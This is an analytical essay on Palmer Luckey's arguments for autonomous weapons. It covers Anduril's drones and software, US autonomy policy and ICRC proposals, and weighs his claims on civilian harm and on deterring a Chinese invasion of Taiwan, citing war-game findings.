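# Palmer Luckey's public case for autonomous weapons

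## Palmer Luckey, Anduril and the meaning of "autonomous weapon"

Palmer Luckey is an American inventor and businessman who became known for Oculus, a virtual-reality headset company that Facebook bought for $2 billion in 2014. In 2017 he founded Anduril Industries, which makes uncrewed aircraft and submarines and the software that directs them. Since 2022 he has told audiences in the United States, Australia and Taiwan that autonomous weapons are necessary and ethically defensible. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

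Luckey's title at Anduril is founder, as stated in *Anduril's Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles* (Terrill, 2026). Some press pages wrongly call him CEO, including *Quote of the day by Anduril CEO Palmer Luckey* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). In autumn 2026 he also became co-leader of Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare whose recommendations could benefit Anduril, according to *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026).

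### What Anduril sells

The older American defense firms usually present an idea to the Pentagon, which pays for development even if it runs late or over budget. Anduril develops products with its own money and then tries to sell them, so its income depends on governments wanting the kind of weapon Luckey recommends. Luckey admits this. In a May 2026 interview with Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution (2026), a think tank at Stanford University, he told skeptics to take his words "with a pound of salt" and to ask the military officers who work with the weapons.

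Anduril had about 7,000 employees at the time of that interview. Robinson put its projected revenue for 2026 at about $4.3 billion, up from $1 billion in 2024, and its valuation at around $60 billion. By November the valuation had reached $90 billion, according to Technopolis News' *Palmer Luckey doesn't deny he's a doomsday prepper* (2026). The contract Luckey talks about most is for an uncrewed US Air Force fighter jet called Fury. Luckey says Anduril won the contract over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, spent $900 million of its own money on the aircraft and the factory, and flew the jet 556 days after signing. In May 2026 an Air Force experimental unit was flying Furies to work out how to fight with them.

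Fury has no cockpit and flies itself alongside crewed fighters. In CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*, a 2025 article that accompanied his appearance on *60 Minutes*, Luckey described it as "doing what you ask it to do, recommending things be done". By that description, people assign the tasks and weigh the recommendations, but the description leaves open who approves firing a missile.

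Roadrunner is a jet-powered interceptor for destroying other drones. It can take off, identify a drone and strike it, and if it finds no target, it lands and can try again. The human role CBS News describes is an override. Luckey says all of Anduril's weapons have a "kill switch" that lets an operator intervene.

Lattice, the company's software platform, connects the machines. It combines and analyzes data from satellites, drones, radar and cameras, moves equipment, and carries out missions faster than a person could. A person gives the orders, but Luckey told CBS News that he wants a single operator to be able to command 100 aircraft. That operator could not study each target as closely as a pilot responsible for one aircraft.

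Customers reportedly used Anduril's Altius drones with less autonomy than the company advertised. When linked through Lattice, the drones can recognize and track targets by themselves and hunt in coordinated groups, and Anduril has marketed them as needing only a supervising operator. But the operator must still make the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026).

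A kill switch works only while a signal can reach the weapon. Luckey told CBS News that Anduril's submarine, the Dive XL, could carry out a monthslong mission without communicating with anyone. The jobs he listed for it were to listen, run, hide and follow, none of which is an attack. No one could use a kill switch to stop an armed machine that operated without communication in the same way.

### One drone attack under three kinds of control

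Suppose a brigade launches a drone toward a road where scouts have reported enemy tanks. The drone is a loitering munition, which circles an area until there is a target and then dives into it. It flies itself to the road, its camera scans the ground, and its software marks one shape as a tank. Up to this point, the attack is the same whatever role a human plays in it.

With a human in the loop, the drone sends the image to an operator and keeps circling. The operator judges whether the shape is a tank, whose it is and whether civilians are nearby, then approves or refuses the attack. The drone dives only after approval, so it doesn't attack if the enemy jams the radio link before then.

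After a person approves an attack, the weapon may still carry it out alone. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing the operator's chosen target after losing the connection. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone raid on Russian airfields, operators picked the target groups on their screens, and onboard software could correct the flight path and set off the explosive if the signal dropped, according to Just Security.

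With a human on the loop, the drone attacks unless someone stops it. The operator watches the same image and has perhaps a few seconds to call off the dive. If the operator is distracted, or is watching forty other drones, the attack goes ahead. In this case, jamming takes away the operator's ability to stop the weapon, so the designers have to decide beforehand whether a drone that loses contact breaks off or continues its attack. A weapon supervised this way is still an autonomous weapon, since it needs no further human action to attack.

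With no supervisor, the last human decision comes at launch. The commander has chosen the area, the hours and the type of target, and the drone selects and attacks an individual tank. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, a drone Russia deployed in February 2025, in roughly these terms. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets where jamming has cut off all contact. The Israeli Harpy, which homes in on enemy radar transmitters, arguably met the definition in the early 1990s, before current AI existed.

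The Pentagon uses slightly different terms. It calls a weapon autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. Its closest term to human in the loop is "semi-autonomous", which covers weapons that attack only what an operator has selected, either individual targets or "specific target groups", such as a particular formation of tanks.

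This is looser than approving each attack, and Just Security describes a case in which it fails. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, it is doubtful that an operator selected those targets, and unclear whether the commander who approved the launch would answer for an unlawful strike.

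The same machine can be semi-autonomous in one army's hands and autonomous in another's, depending on the orders and the settings. The maker of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. After a 2021 United Nations report on the war in Libya, some analysts concluded that Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters there with no data link to an operator. The maker disputes this.

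Luckey uses "autonomy" more broadly than any of these definitions. When Robinson asked him about the future of the US Navy, he described an aircraft carrier with a crew of 120 instead of 5,000 and a destroyer with a crew of 50, and said that lightly crewed ships would be much more common than ships with nobody aboard. Smaller crews do not require a machine to select a human target, which is the step that critics object to, so they are a good argument for automation but only a weak one for that step.

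### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, although news reports often say that it does. The Department of Defense sets the rules in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Its central requirement is that the design of a weapon leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

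The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" in that phrase is deliberately flexible and varies with the weapon and the setting. "Judgment" means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and determine that the use will comply with the law of war. It does not mean manual control. In principle, all three versions of the drone attack could meet this standard. Before the 2023 reissue, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy.

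The directive is stricter about procedure. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request more input from the operator. If its behavior changes, for instance through machine learning, developers must test it again.

A covered autonomous weapon also needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times, joined by the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for "urgent military need", though the law now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. The rules do not cover mines, so they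 do not apply to the land mines that Luckey compares with autonomous weapons.

The public does not know whether any weapon has been through this process. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States is developing autonomous weapons or already has them. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the military does not currently authorize fully autonomous offensive weapons, but adds that the Pentagon has never said so directly. Luckey is therefore defending weapons that American rules already permit, subject to review.

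On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. This is the policy's first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending on July 24, according to Just Security, and the requirements described above are those of the 2023 version.

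A Senate committee approved draft rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, while the House version of the bill leaves more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It was uncertain whether the Senate draft would become law.

### Where Luckey has made his case

His main public statements run from 2022 to late 2026.

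- 2022: Luckey spoke in Sydney, Australia, a country that has since become a customer for the Dive XL.
- October 2024: He made the case at Pepperdine University, a Christian university in Malibu, California.
- April 2025: In a TED talk he described a war in which China shoots down American jets one by one and Taiwan falls within weeks.
- May 2025: On *60 Minutes* he said that the choice was between smart weapons and dumb ones, and gave a land mine as his example of a dumb one.
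- Summer 2025: He spoke at National Taiwan University in Taipei, on the island that his war scenario concerns.
- December 2025: He defended the use of AI in weapons on *Fox News Sunday*, an American political interview program.
- May 2026: In the Hoover Institution interview he rejected Henry Kissinger's warning that nobody can predict what AI fighter planes will do when they meet, saying that engineers can build software that responds identically every time.
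- June 2026: Afifi-Sabet gave fresh circulation to his line that there is "no moral high ground in using inferior technology."
- October 2026: Terrill reported his forecast of missiles from car factories and battles fought underground.
- November 2026: At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit he said that old computer systems were adapting too slowly to AI-powered attacks, Technopolis News reported.

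Luckey repeats three arguments in these appearances. He says that a country gains no moral high ground by refusing autonomous weapons, that large numbers of them would deter China from attacking Taiwan, and that elected governments, not the companies that make the weapons, should decide how to use them.

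## The claim that refusing autonomous weapons carries no moral high ground

Many critics of autonomous weapons hold that no machine should ever decide to kill a person. Luckey thinks that following this rule can lead to worse results than breaking it. He made the case most fully in the question session after his TED talk, *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III* (2025), and repeated it on *Fox News Sunday*, as Thubron reported in *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*.

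1. Decisions about killing are so serious that whoever makes them must use the best technology available, be as certain as possible, and minimize collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians.
2. AI can improve these decisions. It can let a weapon distinguish a military target from a bystander where a cruder weapon would hit both.
3. A country that rejects AI in weapons, so that it can say no robot ever decides who dies, gives up those better results.
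4. Giving up better results to keep a clean rule is "an abdication of responsibility".
5. Refusing the technology therefore carries no moral high ground.

The argument also depends on Luckey's premise from *60 Minutes* that the choice is between smart weapons and dumb ones. Without that premise, the third step fails, because an army could also avoid hitting bystanders by not firing at all.

Few people would dispute the first premise, but "the best technology" covers both software that recognizes a tank and permission for that software to attack without approval. An army that keeps a human in the loop can use the software without giving it that permission, so it has not refused AI. To show that this army is acting irresponsibly, Luckey would have to show that removing the operator spares more bystanders. Instead, his reasons for removing the operator are about winning. He argues that there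 will be too many machines for each to have its own operator, and that an enemy can jam the link.

Luckey wants people to judge autonomous weapons "problem by problem", asking whether each use is ethical and whether someone takes responsibility for the force. He does not defend every such weapon, but he objects to rejecting a whole category of technology in advance.

### The land mine and the school bus

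Luckey's favorite example is a land mine that cannot distinguish a school bus full of children from Russian armor. He says there is nothing noble about keeping AI out of such a mine. A simple anti-tank mine explodes under a heavy weight, and a loaded bus is heavy enough.

The landmine example suits Luckey's case unusually well because a mine is already autonomous. Once soldiers have laid it, nobody approves the explosion. Better sensors would make the mine more selective without taking any decision away from a person. But if software replaced a drone operator, the army would gain the software's accuracy and lose the operator's judgment, and it would have to decide which mattered more.

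International law treats mines differently depending on what sets them off. The 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer mines that explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. The convention does not ban mines that only a vehicle sets off, like those in Luckey's example. Those fall under the 1996 version of Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which binds all three countries. It forbids armies to aim mines at civilians or lay them indiscriminately. It also requires the parties to take feasible precautions, such as fences, signs and warnings, to record their minefields, and to clear them after the fighting.

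An army may therefore own the crude mine, but leaving one unmarked on a school bus route would probably already be illegal. Keeping mines off that road is a third option, which Luckey's comparison leaves out. Governments also had a choice about how to respond to anti-personnel mines, and they first restricted them and then moved to a full ban, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recounts in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

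Suppose 100 civilian vehicles and 10 tanks use a road, and two weapons would each hit every tank. The first fires at everything that passes. The second recognizes tanks but has a 5% false-alarm rate, so it also attacks 5 of the 100 civilian vehicles.

| Choice | Tanks hit | Civilian vehicles hit |
|---|---|---|
| No weapon | 0 | 0 |
| Weapon that fires at everything, one road | 10 | 100 |
| Weapon with 5% false alarms, one road | 10 | 5 |
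| Weapon with 5% false alarms, 20 roads | 200 | 100 |

Luckey is plainly right about a single road if the army was going to use one of the two weapons there anyway. If commanders would otherwise have left the road alone, the smarter weapon adds five civilian vehicles to the toll. If they use it on 20 roads because it is more accurate, the toll is back to 100. This possibility is especially relevant to Luckey because he told the TED audience that Anduril's software makes it possible to "deploy millions of weapons".

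A defender of the weapon could answer that it also destroys 200 tanks on the 20 roads. That is half a civilian vehicle for each tank, compared with ten for the cruder weapon. This is a good answer if the army needed to destroy all 200. The defender could add that the zero in the first row is incomplete, because tanks that nobody stops may shell a town.

The false-alarm rate also means little without knowing how many civilian vehicles use the road. On the first road, 5 of the 15 vehicles hit are civilian, or a third. If 1,000 civilian vehicles used the road instead of 100, the same weapon would hit 50 of them along with the 10 tanks, and five-sixths of the vehicles it hit would be civilian.

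### Autonomy is old, but under narrow conditions

At TED, Luckey argued that people have separated the design of a weapon from the moment of violence for thousands of years. His examples included pit traps, spike traps and anti-ship mines. Anti-radiation missiles, which seek out the launch sites of anti-aircraft missiles, have been in use for decades. The Aegis system on American destroyers can lock on to a target and fire without human intervention, and close-in defenses on most American warships shoot down incoming missiles and drones. Luckey says critics who ask him not to open Pandora's box are asking him to shove everything back into it.

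Luckey is right that autonomous weapons have existed for years. The ICRC also counts mines, close-in defenses and some loitering munitions as autonomous weapons, or as having autonomous modes. But it adds that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and use most of them only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time, with the exception of mines. In *Killer Robots*, Human Rights Watch accepts that some autonomous weapons have long existed, but notes their limits in type, duration, area and setting.

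These limits explain much of why the old weapons are acceptable. A missile diving at a ship is hostile, and it cannot surrender. Luckey's best evidence about recognition also concerns a large military object, a destroyer. In the Hoover Institution interview, he said that its heat, outline, electronic emissions and wake make it impossible to mistake for a fishing boat, and that he would bet his life on every detection. This is believable for a destroyer in open water.

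People are harder to classify. A farmer carrying a rifle and a fighter out of uniform may look the same to a thermal camera. A soldier who drops his weapon to surrender gives off the same heat as before, but the law of war now protects him. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC says it can hardly imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be aimed at people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Its concern covers wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians.

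Anduril's Sentry towers watch about 35% of the southern US border, and Luckey told reporters that their AI can tell humans from animals with an extremely high level of confidence, according to *Hegseth*, a December 2025 article in The Federalist. But the difference between soldiers and civilians is one of legal status rather than shape and movement. Mistakes are also less serious at the border, where a tower that confuses a coyote with a person sends a patrol on a wasted trip.

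Luckey has pointed out that the categories are open to dispute, asking in SpyCast's *Palmer Luckey on the Next Generation of Intelligence* (2026) who gets to define "target", "innocent" and "civilian". He was arguing that elected governments, not AI companies, should settle such questions. If people have to settle them, better cameras alone won't resolve the dispute.

### Does the argument answer the Red Cross?

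Some opponents want to ban autonomous weapons entirely. In May 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and said that international law should ban them. Luckey's argument is a direct reply to that position.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot adequately predict and those that directly target human beings. An ICRC official said in August 2026 that the organization was not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Guterres joined the ICRC's president that month in calling for a treaty that prohibits these two kinds, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

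The ICRC would allow the rest under restrictions, mainly that they attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars, missiles and warships. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus can change status with its use. In the ICRC's example, a bus that an army borrows to move troops is a lawful target only while it serves that purpose. Once it goes back to carrying passengers, the law protects it again, but its shape has not changed, so a weapon already sent to find it might kill the passengers.

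The ICRC also wants to limit how long, how widely and on what scale such weapons operate. It would confine them to places without civilians and require effective human supervision and a way to deactivate them. It reasons that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. The commander therefore has to judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, and can do so only if there are few possibilities.

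Under these rules, an anti-tank mine that recognized tanks would pass the test on targets. But if school buses used the road, both that mine and the crude one would fail the test on location, and the ICRC would allow neither there. Luckey could fairly object that invading armies use ordinary roads, and that a defender who may mine only empty ground loses an important way to stop them. That would be a serious disagreement about how much military advantage to give up to protect civilians, and the school bus example does not settle it.

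One of Luckey's stock replies to critics is weaker. He told CBS News that he likes to ask them whether NATO should carry squirt guns or slingshots. The question has some force against anyone who would disarm NATO, but the Red Cross would let NATO keep Aegis, close-in defenses, and autonomous weapons that hunt tanks.

Luckey's own company has a rule much like those the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes. In a March 2026 interview with *The Axios Show*, reported by Defence Connect's *Tech talk*, he said that Anduril had never built facial recognition into any of its systems. He called it the wrong tool for the final stage of targeting because it can be wrong and people can deliberately fool it. He justifies this standing rule against one use of one technology by comparing the gains with the likely errors, and the ICRC applies similar reasoning to weapons that target people.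 Luckey could say that facial recognition is only one method and that other sensors might do better. The two sides would then disagree about evidence, and neither would be abdicating responsibility.

In the same interview, Luckey gave a better example of his objection to broad bans. He said that soldiers at a checkpoint may not use pepper spray as an offensive weapon because it falls under the rules on chemical weapons, so if a driver seems threatening, they have no option between shouting and shooting. A ban meant to prevent cruelty may therefore push soldiers toward killing. But he also said that he would not build biological weapons, so he rejects at least one category outright.

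### How often do the weapons make mistakes?

The second premise, that AI distinguishes targets from bystanders better, is a claim about error rates. Luckey told the TED audience that AI increases precision and reduces collateral damage, but he cited no test. Stanford CIS's *Palmer Luckey's second act* reproduces remarks to CNN Business by Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School and a spokesman for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. "What are the error rates for misidentifying things?" Asaro asked, adding that nobody really knows without being able to test the system.

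A useful test would measure mistaken attacks per civilian encountered, in realistic surroundings and with an enemy trying to deceive the sensors, and compare that rate with the rate for human operators looking at the same images. Luckey's bet about the destroyer does not provide this comparison. The long record of ship defenses also helps little, because navies have mostly used them where there were few civilians to mistake for targets. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch refers to its research on Israel's automated digital tools. Tools that help people choose targets can contribute to civilian deaths, but evidence about them does not show how often a weapon attacking by itself would make mistakes.

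Luckey told SpyCast that some Anduril products had not worked as intended. He said the company catches most faults in testing but some reach the field, and that it can send out software updates every night. Fast repairs are an advantage, but they come too late for anyone a fault has already killed. They also mean that a weapon may be running newer software than the version in its last full test.

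The case for autonomous weapons requires only that they do better than people. Ron Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that engineers could program them never to break the laws of war. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) quotes Paul Scharre's summary of Arkin's view, which says that machines feel no anger or fear and do not seek revenge. Article 36 is a campaign group that wants to ban weapons that target people directly or that nobody can meaningfully control. An argument by the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller also supports Luckey's case. Heller argued in 2023 that critics compare machines with an idealized soldier who sees clearly and reasons calmly, when real soldiers in combat often do neither.

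Both points weaken the assumption that a human decision is a good one, but neither provides the missing numbers. Arkin's weapon would have to recognize a surrender before it could follow the rule against shooting people who surrender, and a machine that cannot panic can still get this wrong and kill a protected person.

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that armies have a duty to use remotely piloted drones when these spare their own soldiers needless risk. This supports Luckey's hope of putting fewer Americans in danger. But a remote pilot still decides whom to attack, and Strawser later co-wrote a paper objecting to weapons that select targets without a human.

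### The dignity objection

Some critics would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake. They hold that a machine wrongs the people it kills, guilty or innocent, because it cannot understand what it is taking from them. An ICRC expert said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", JURIST reported. If this is right, Luckey's first premise is incomplete, because minimizing collateral damage would not be enough. Enemy soldiers would also be entitled to have a human decide whether to kill them.

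*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity and also argues that they would violate the rights to life, privacy, peaceful assembly and remedy. It covers policing as well as war because the two groups expect police forces to use the weapons too. Luckey's example of Russian armor has no bearing on policing. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort, and a weapon that recognized its target perfectly might still be unable to judge whether an officer could have talked the person down.

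Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz dispute the idea that killing without emotion is an improvement. *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) points out that systematic killing has accompanied some of the worst episodes in history. It argues that autonomous weapons encourage people to value their targets less and weaken the moral agency of those who use force. Renic and Schwarz are partly worried about different atrocities than Arkin is. A frightened or vengeful soldier may murder prisoners, and a machine without feelings would not do so out of anger. But a government may also order a massacre, and then a soldier's horror at the order is one of the few things that can stop it, while a machine that obeyed its commander would carry it out.

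The hardest problem for the dignity objection is that it seems to condemn conventional weapons too. An artillery crew kills people it never sees, and a cruise missile does not understand what a life is worth. Michael Skerker, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins acknowledge this difficulty in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They answer that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings. A commander who lets a machine choose the target breaks that bargain, while an artillery officer who chooses the target does not.

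This reasoning is meant to protect soldiers, whereas Luckey is talking about children on a bus. The two concerns conflict only if taking the human out of the decision saves children, so the dispute again depends on Asaro's question about error rates. If it does, Luckey has a strong reply, since it is hard to explain to a parent why a soldier's claim to be killed by a human rather than a machine should come first.

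## The claim that autonomous weapons would deter China

Luckey's second argument is that autonomous weapons would prevent a war. At TED, he described two versions of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, a self-governing democracy that China claims as its territory.

In the first version, Chinese missiles knock out Taiwan's air bases and command centers before its forces can fire a shot. The United States tries to help but does not have enough weapons, or enough ships and aircraft to carry them. It uses up its precision munitions in eight days, and Taiwan falls within weeks.

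The second version opens with the same missiles, but allied countries have already stationed a fleet of AI-driven drones nearby. The drones launch within seconds and intercept bombers and cruise missiles. Uncrewed submarines and warships attack from unpredictable places, and "robotic sentries" on the ground help stop the landing before any Chinese soldier gets ashore. Luckey hopes Chinese leaders would foresee this and never attack. This is deterrence by denial, preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail.

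His reasoning has these steps:

1. China has the world's largest navy and missile arsenal, and its factories keep adding to them.
2. The United States can't match those numbers with crewed ships and jets.
3. It can mass-produce cheaper machines, as it mass-produced bombers in the Second World War.
4. There would be too many machines for each to have its own pilot.
5. China could also defeat remote control by jamming the radio links.
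6. The machines must therefore be able to act alone.
7. Facing enough of them, China would expect to lose and would not attack.

Luckey adds that if the United States doesn't lead in military AI, authoritarian governments will, and they won't care about American ethical norms.

### Checking the figures

The eight-day figure is roughly right for one kind of missile. In war games by CSIS, American forces used up 440 long-range anti-ship missiles in three to seven days, according to slides published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. But 500 long-range missiles built mainly to hit targets on land lasted about 30 days, and American forces left 800 shorter-range ones unused because they would have had to fly too close to fire them. Running out of the weapon it most needed against an invasion fleet is a serious problem for the United States, but it still had other precision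 munitions.

Luckey also said that China has 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. That number comes from a US Office of Naval Intelligence slide that circulated in 2023, which listed China's capacity as about 23.2 million tons and America's as under 100,000. Most of the Chinese tonnage is merchant shipping, so the ratio is a poor measure of how the two navies compare today. It better indicates how quickly each country could replace its losses in a long war.

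His claim that Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced chips matches a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. They estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips in 2019. The share is probably lower now that Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, also makes advanced chips in Arizona. Luckey wants to deter a war and not just win one because even a successful defense could wreck the factories that make most of these chips.

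Luckey cited Ford's production of a B-24 bomber every 63 minutes as an example of what mass production can do. Ford reached that rate in 1944, more than two years after the United States entered World War II, so a country that waits until war begins to start building may be too late.

There is newer evidence that weapons can be much cheaper. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that the company Castelion was developing hypersonic missiles for less than $500,000 each. Michael said the Pentagon now pays $50 million for each one, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. If Castelion succeeds, its missiles would cost less than 1% as much.

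### Do the machines have to act alone?

A weapon can be cheap and plentiful without choosing its own targets. Suppose Taiwan has 1,000 drones for attacking ships and one operator for every 100, the ratio Luckey told CBS News he wants. If an operator needs 30 seconds to study an image and approve an attack, the ten operators can approve all 1,000 attacks in 50 minutes. The Taiwan Strait is about 100 miles wide, and a ship traveling at 20 knots takes more than four hours to cross it. As long as the radio links work, a shortage of pilots is not a good reason to let drones attack ships without human approval.

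Incoming missiles are different because they leave seconds to respond, but even the Red Cross would allow automatic defenses against them.

Jamming is a better reason for autonomy, though some partial solutions keep a human in the loop. Both sides in Ukraine fly some drones on fiber-optic cables, which cannot be jammed but limit the drones' range. An operator can also choose a ship while the link still works and let the drone finish the attack. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advised Taiwan to invest in "autonomous terminal guidance", software that steers the last part of the flight, according to USNI News' *‘Hellscape’ Swarms Could Be as Cost Effective Taiwan Defense, Says Report* (2024).

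Neither solution works if a drone has to search beyond radio range for a ship that no one has found yet. Luckey's argument for full autonomy is convincing in that case, and the targets would be warships in a war zone, which are relatively easy to recognize. The argument is much less convincing for the robotic sentries, which would operate on Taiwanese soil, where civilians and Taiwan's own soldiers would be close to the invaders.

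### When would an attacker choose war?

Luckey's theory of deterrence is that countries go to war only when they disagree about who will win. He told the TED audience that Putin invaded Ukraine because he thought he could win. The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey made a similar argument in *The Causes of War* (1973), writing that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength and end when the fighting brings them to agree.

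In a hypothetical example, an attacker values victory at 100 and peace at zero, and expects war to bring losses of 30 whether it wins or not. With a 50% chance of winning, its expected gain is 50, which leaves 20 after losses, so it attacks. With a 20% chance, its expected gain is 20, which leaves minus 10, so it stays at peace. The break-even chance is 30%, and autonomous weapons deter this attacker if they push its own estimate of its chance of winning below that.

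The result also depends on how much the attacker values peace. If its leaders believe that they are permanently losing Taiwan, they may value peace at minus 15. Attacking with a 20% chance of success is then less bad than peace, even though both sides agree that the attacker will probably lose.

Deterrence can also fail because of timing. Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of winning today and expects a 50% chance in five years. If the defender starts building a drone force that would cut the later chance to 20%, the attacker has a reason to attack before the force is ready.

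| Attacker's choice | Defender does nothing | Defender builds drones |
|---|---|---|
| Attack today | 10 | 10 |
| Wait five years, then decide | 20 | 0 |

The attacker prefers to wait if the defender does nothing, but once the defender announces the drones, the attacker does better by striking before they arrive. This danger goes away if the attacker's current chance of success is below 30%, so a country that plans a buildup needs existing forces strong enough to protect it in the meantime.

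Luckey ended his talk by saying that autonomous weapons would prevent a repeat of Pearl Harbor. But Japan attacked in 1941 partly because its chances of winning a war were getting worse. Congress had ordered a huge fleet the year before, and an American oil embargo was draining Japan's reserves.

The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that disagreement about strength is not enough to explain a war. War is destructive, so there is usually a deal that both sides should prefer. If two countries each have a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and war does 30 worth of damage to each, then each expects 20 from fighting, and both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 20. Fearon argued that they may still fight because each has private information about its strength and a reason to bluff, or because neither can trust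 the other to keep a deal once the balance of power changes. Luckey's theory covers the problem of private information but doesn't address this lack of trust.

Autonomous weapons make the first problem worse. A satellite can count aircraft carriers, but a thousand drones look the same from above whether their software is excellent or useless. Anduril can demonstrate the software, but a convincing demonstration may help China work out how to defeat it. If Anduril merely says the software works, China has good reason to suspect a bluff.

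### What war games have found

*The First Battle of the Next War* (CSIS, 2023) reports the results of 24 wargames of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Breaking Defense (2022) described the rules used earlier in the project. Each turn covered three to four days of fighting, and most games lasted three to four weeks. Taiwan's forces could not move in the first turn, Japan lent its bases but fought only if attacked, and no one could use nuclear weapons.

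In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but they lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops, and Taiwan's economy was left in ruins. This result weakens Luckey's first scenario, because Taiwan usually did not fall within weeks even without the drone fleet in his second. He can still reply, with good reason, that deterrence is supposed to avoid a victory with such heavy losses.

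CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) tested drones more directly, using a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based war game in which teams choose their moves. It expects drones to play a critical role in several missions and urges the United States and Taiwan to buy them now. But lead author Stacie Pettyjohn found that drones in Ukraine had not yet revolutionized warfare. CNAS researchers also caution against reading too much into any single exercise. Describing a different one to Congress, Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick wrote that such exercises "are not intended to be predictive".

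In Luckey's scenario, autonomous weapons stop the landing at once. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, has a more modest plan. He wants to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would make the Chinese military miserable for a month and buy time for other forces, according to the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026).

Machines that react within seconds could also start or widen a war by accident. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the research institute RAND described a war game set in a future Asian crisis in which AI and autonomous systems were widely used. The speed of the machines led to escalation that the players had not intended. This was one game, so it shows how such an accident could happen but not how likely it is. Wong and colleagues also suggested that crewed forces may deter better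 than uncrewed ones, because a country that puts its own troops at risk shows that it is serious, while an enemy may think it can shoot down a drone without starting a war.

A successful defense would bring a different danger. Some analysts think China might break its promise not to use nuclear weapons first if its invasion were failing, according to a report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024). Three runs of the war game in that report ended in nuclear catastrophe. The report recommends that the United States prepare to win a conventional war while offering China a way to back down without humiliation. Luckey's second scenario includes no such offer.

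China could also blockade Taiwan instead of invading. At CSIS's *Report Launch* for a blockade war game, the researchers said that if no supplies got through, Taiwan would run out of coal by the ninth week and electricity production would fall to 20%, enough only for emergency services. Drones that sink landing craft would not solve this problem, because Taiwan would have to get fuel ships safely into port, perhaps with crewed escorts.

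### The arms race and China's factories

Luckey is right that China will not wait for the United States. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), a review of Chinese military writings from 2020 to 2024, reports that the Chinese military is developing autonomous drone swarms and that Chinese experts have discussed using drones in a landing on Taiwan or a blockade. American restraint alone would probably not stop that work.

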